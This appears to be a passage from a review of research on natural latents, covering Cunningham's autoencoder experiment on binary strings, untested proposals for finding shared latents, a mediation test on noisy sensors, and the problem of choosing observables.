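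Cunningham, in *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, tested a related idea on random binary strings. Eight autoencoders each compressed a string into half as many numbers. Training encouraged those numbers to match the first half of the string, but the autoencoders also encoded the second half in small variations around those values. Cunningham then froze the decoders and trained a new encoder whose output had to work with any randomly picked decoder. The decoders could still reconstruct the first half, but most of the second half was lost because each autoencoder had encoded it differently. This shows that requiring agreement can filter out codes specific to one autoencoder. But all the encoders received the same complete string, so the experiment didn't test whether separate observables determine the latent, and it didn't measure mediation or redundancy error. Cunningham planned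 to try images next and perhaps language models.

Other proposals have not been tested. A commenter on *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* suggested training one network to find the largest recoverable variable and others to find recoverable variables as different from it as possible, then checking whether the first network had missed anything. *approximate natural latents have exact prices* proposes testing whether neural networks drop weakly shared features one at a time, as the Gaussian theory predicts.

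The proposal that takes the least computation is to test for three observables that each mediate between the other two. This test needs no optimization, because all the errors can be calculated by counting recorded values. Once such a triple is found, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* recommends computing the function that the three share. For the noisy sensors, using the third report as a latent for the first two gives three errors of 0.091 bits each, or 0.273 bits in total. A constant latent gives a total error of 0.320 bits, so the third report is only slightly better.

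Any such study would also have to choose its observables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents divide the world into the same observables, and a search takes that division as given. Adragna points out that a single dataset can contain a huge number of natural latents. In a collection of twenty dogs, all the dogs share the latent "dog", but the grey dogs with three legs share something more, and so might any other of the more than one million subsets. A low total error shows that a latent fits the chosen subset, but not that another person or an AI system would have chosen the same subset.
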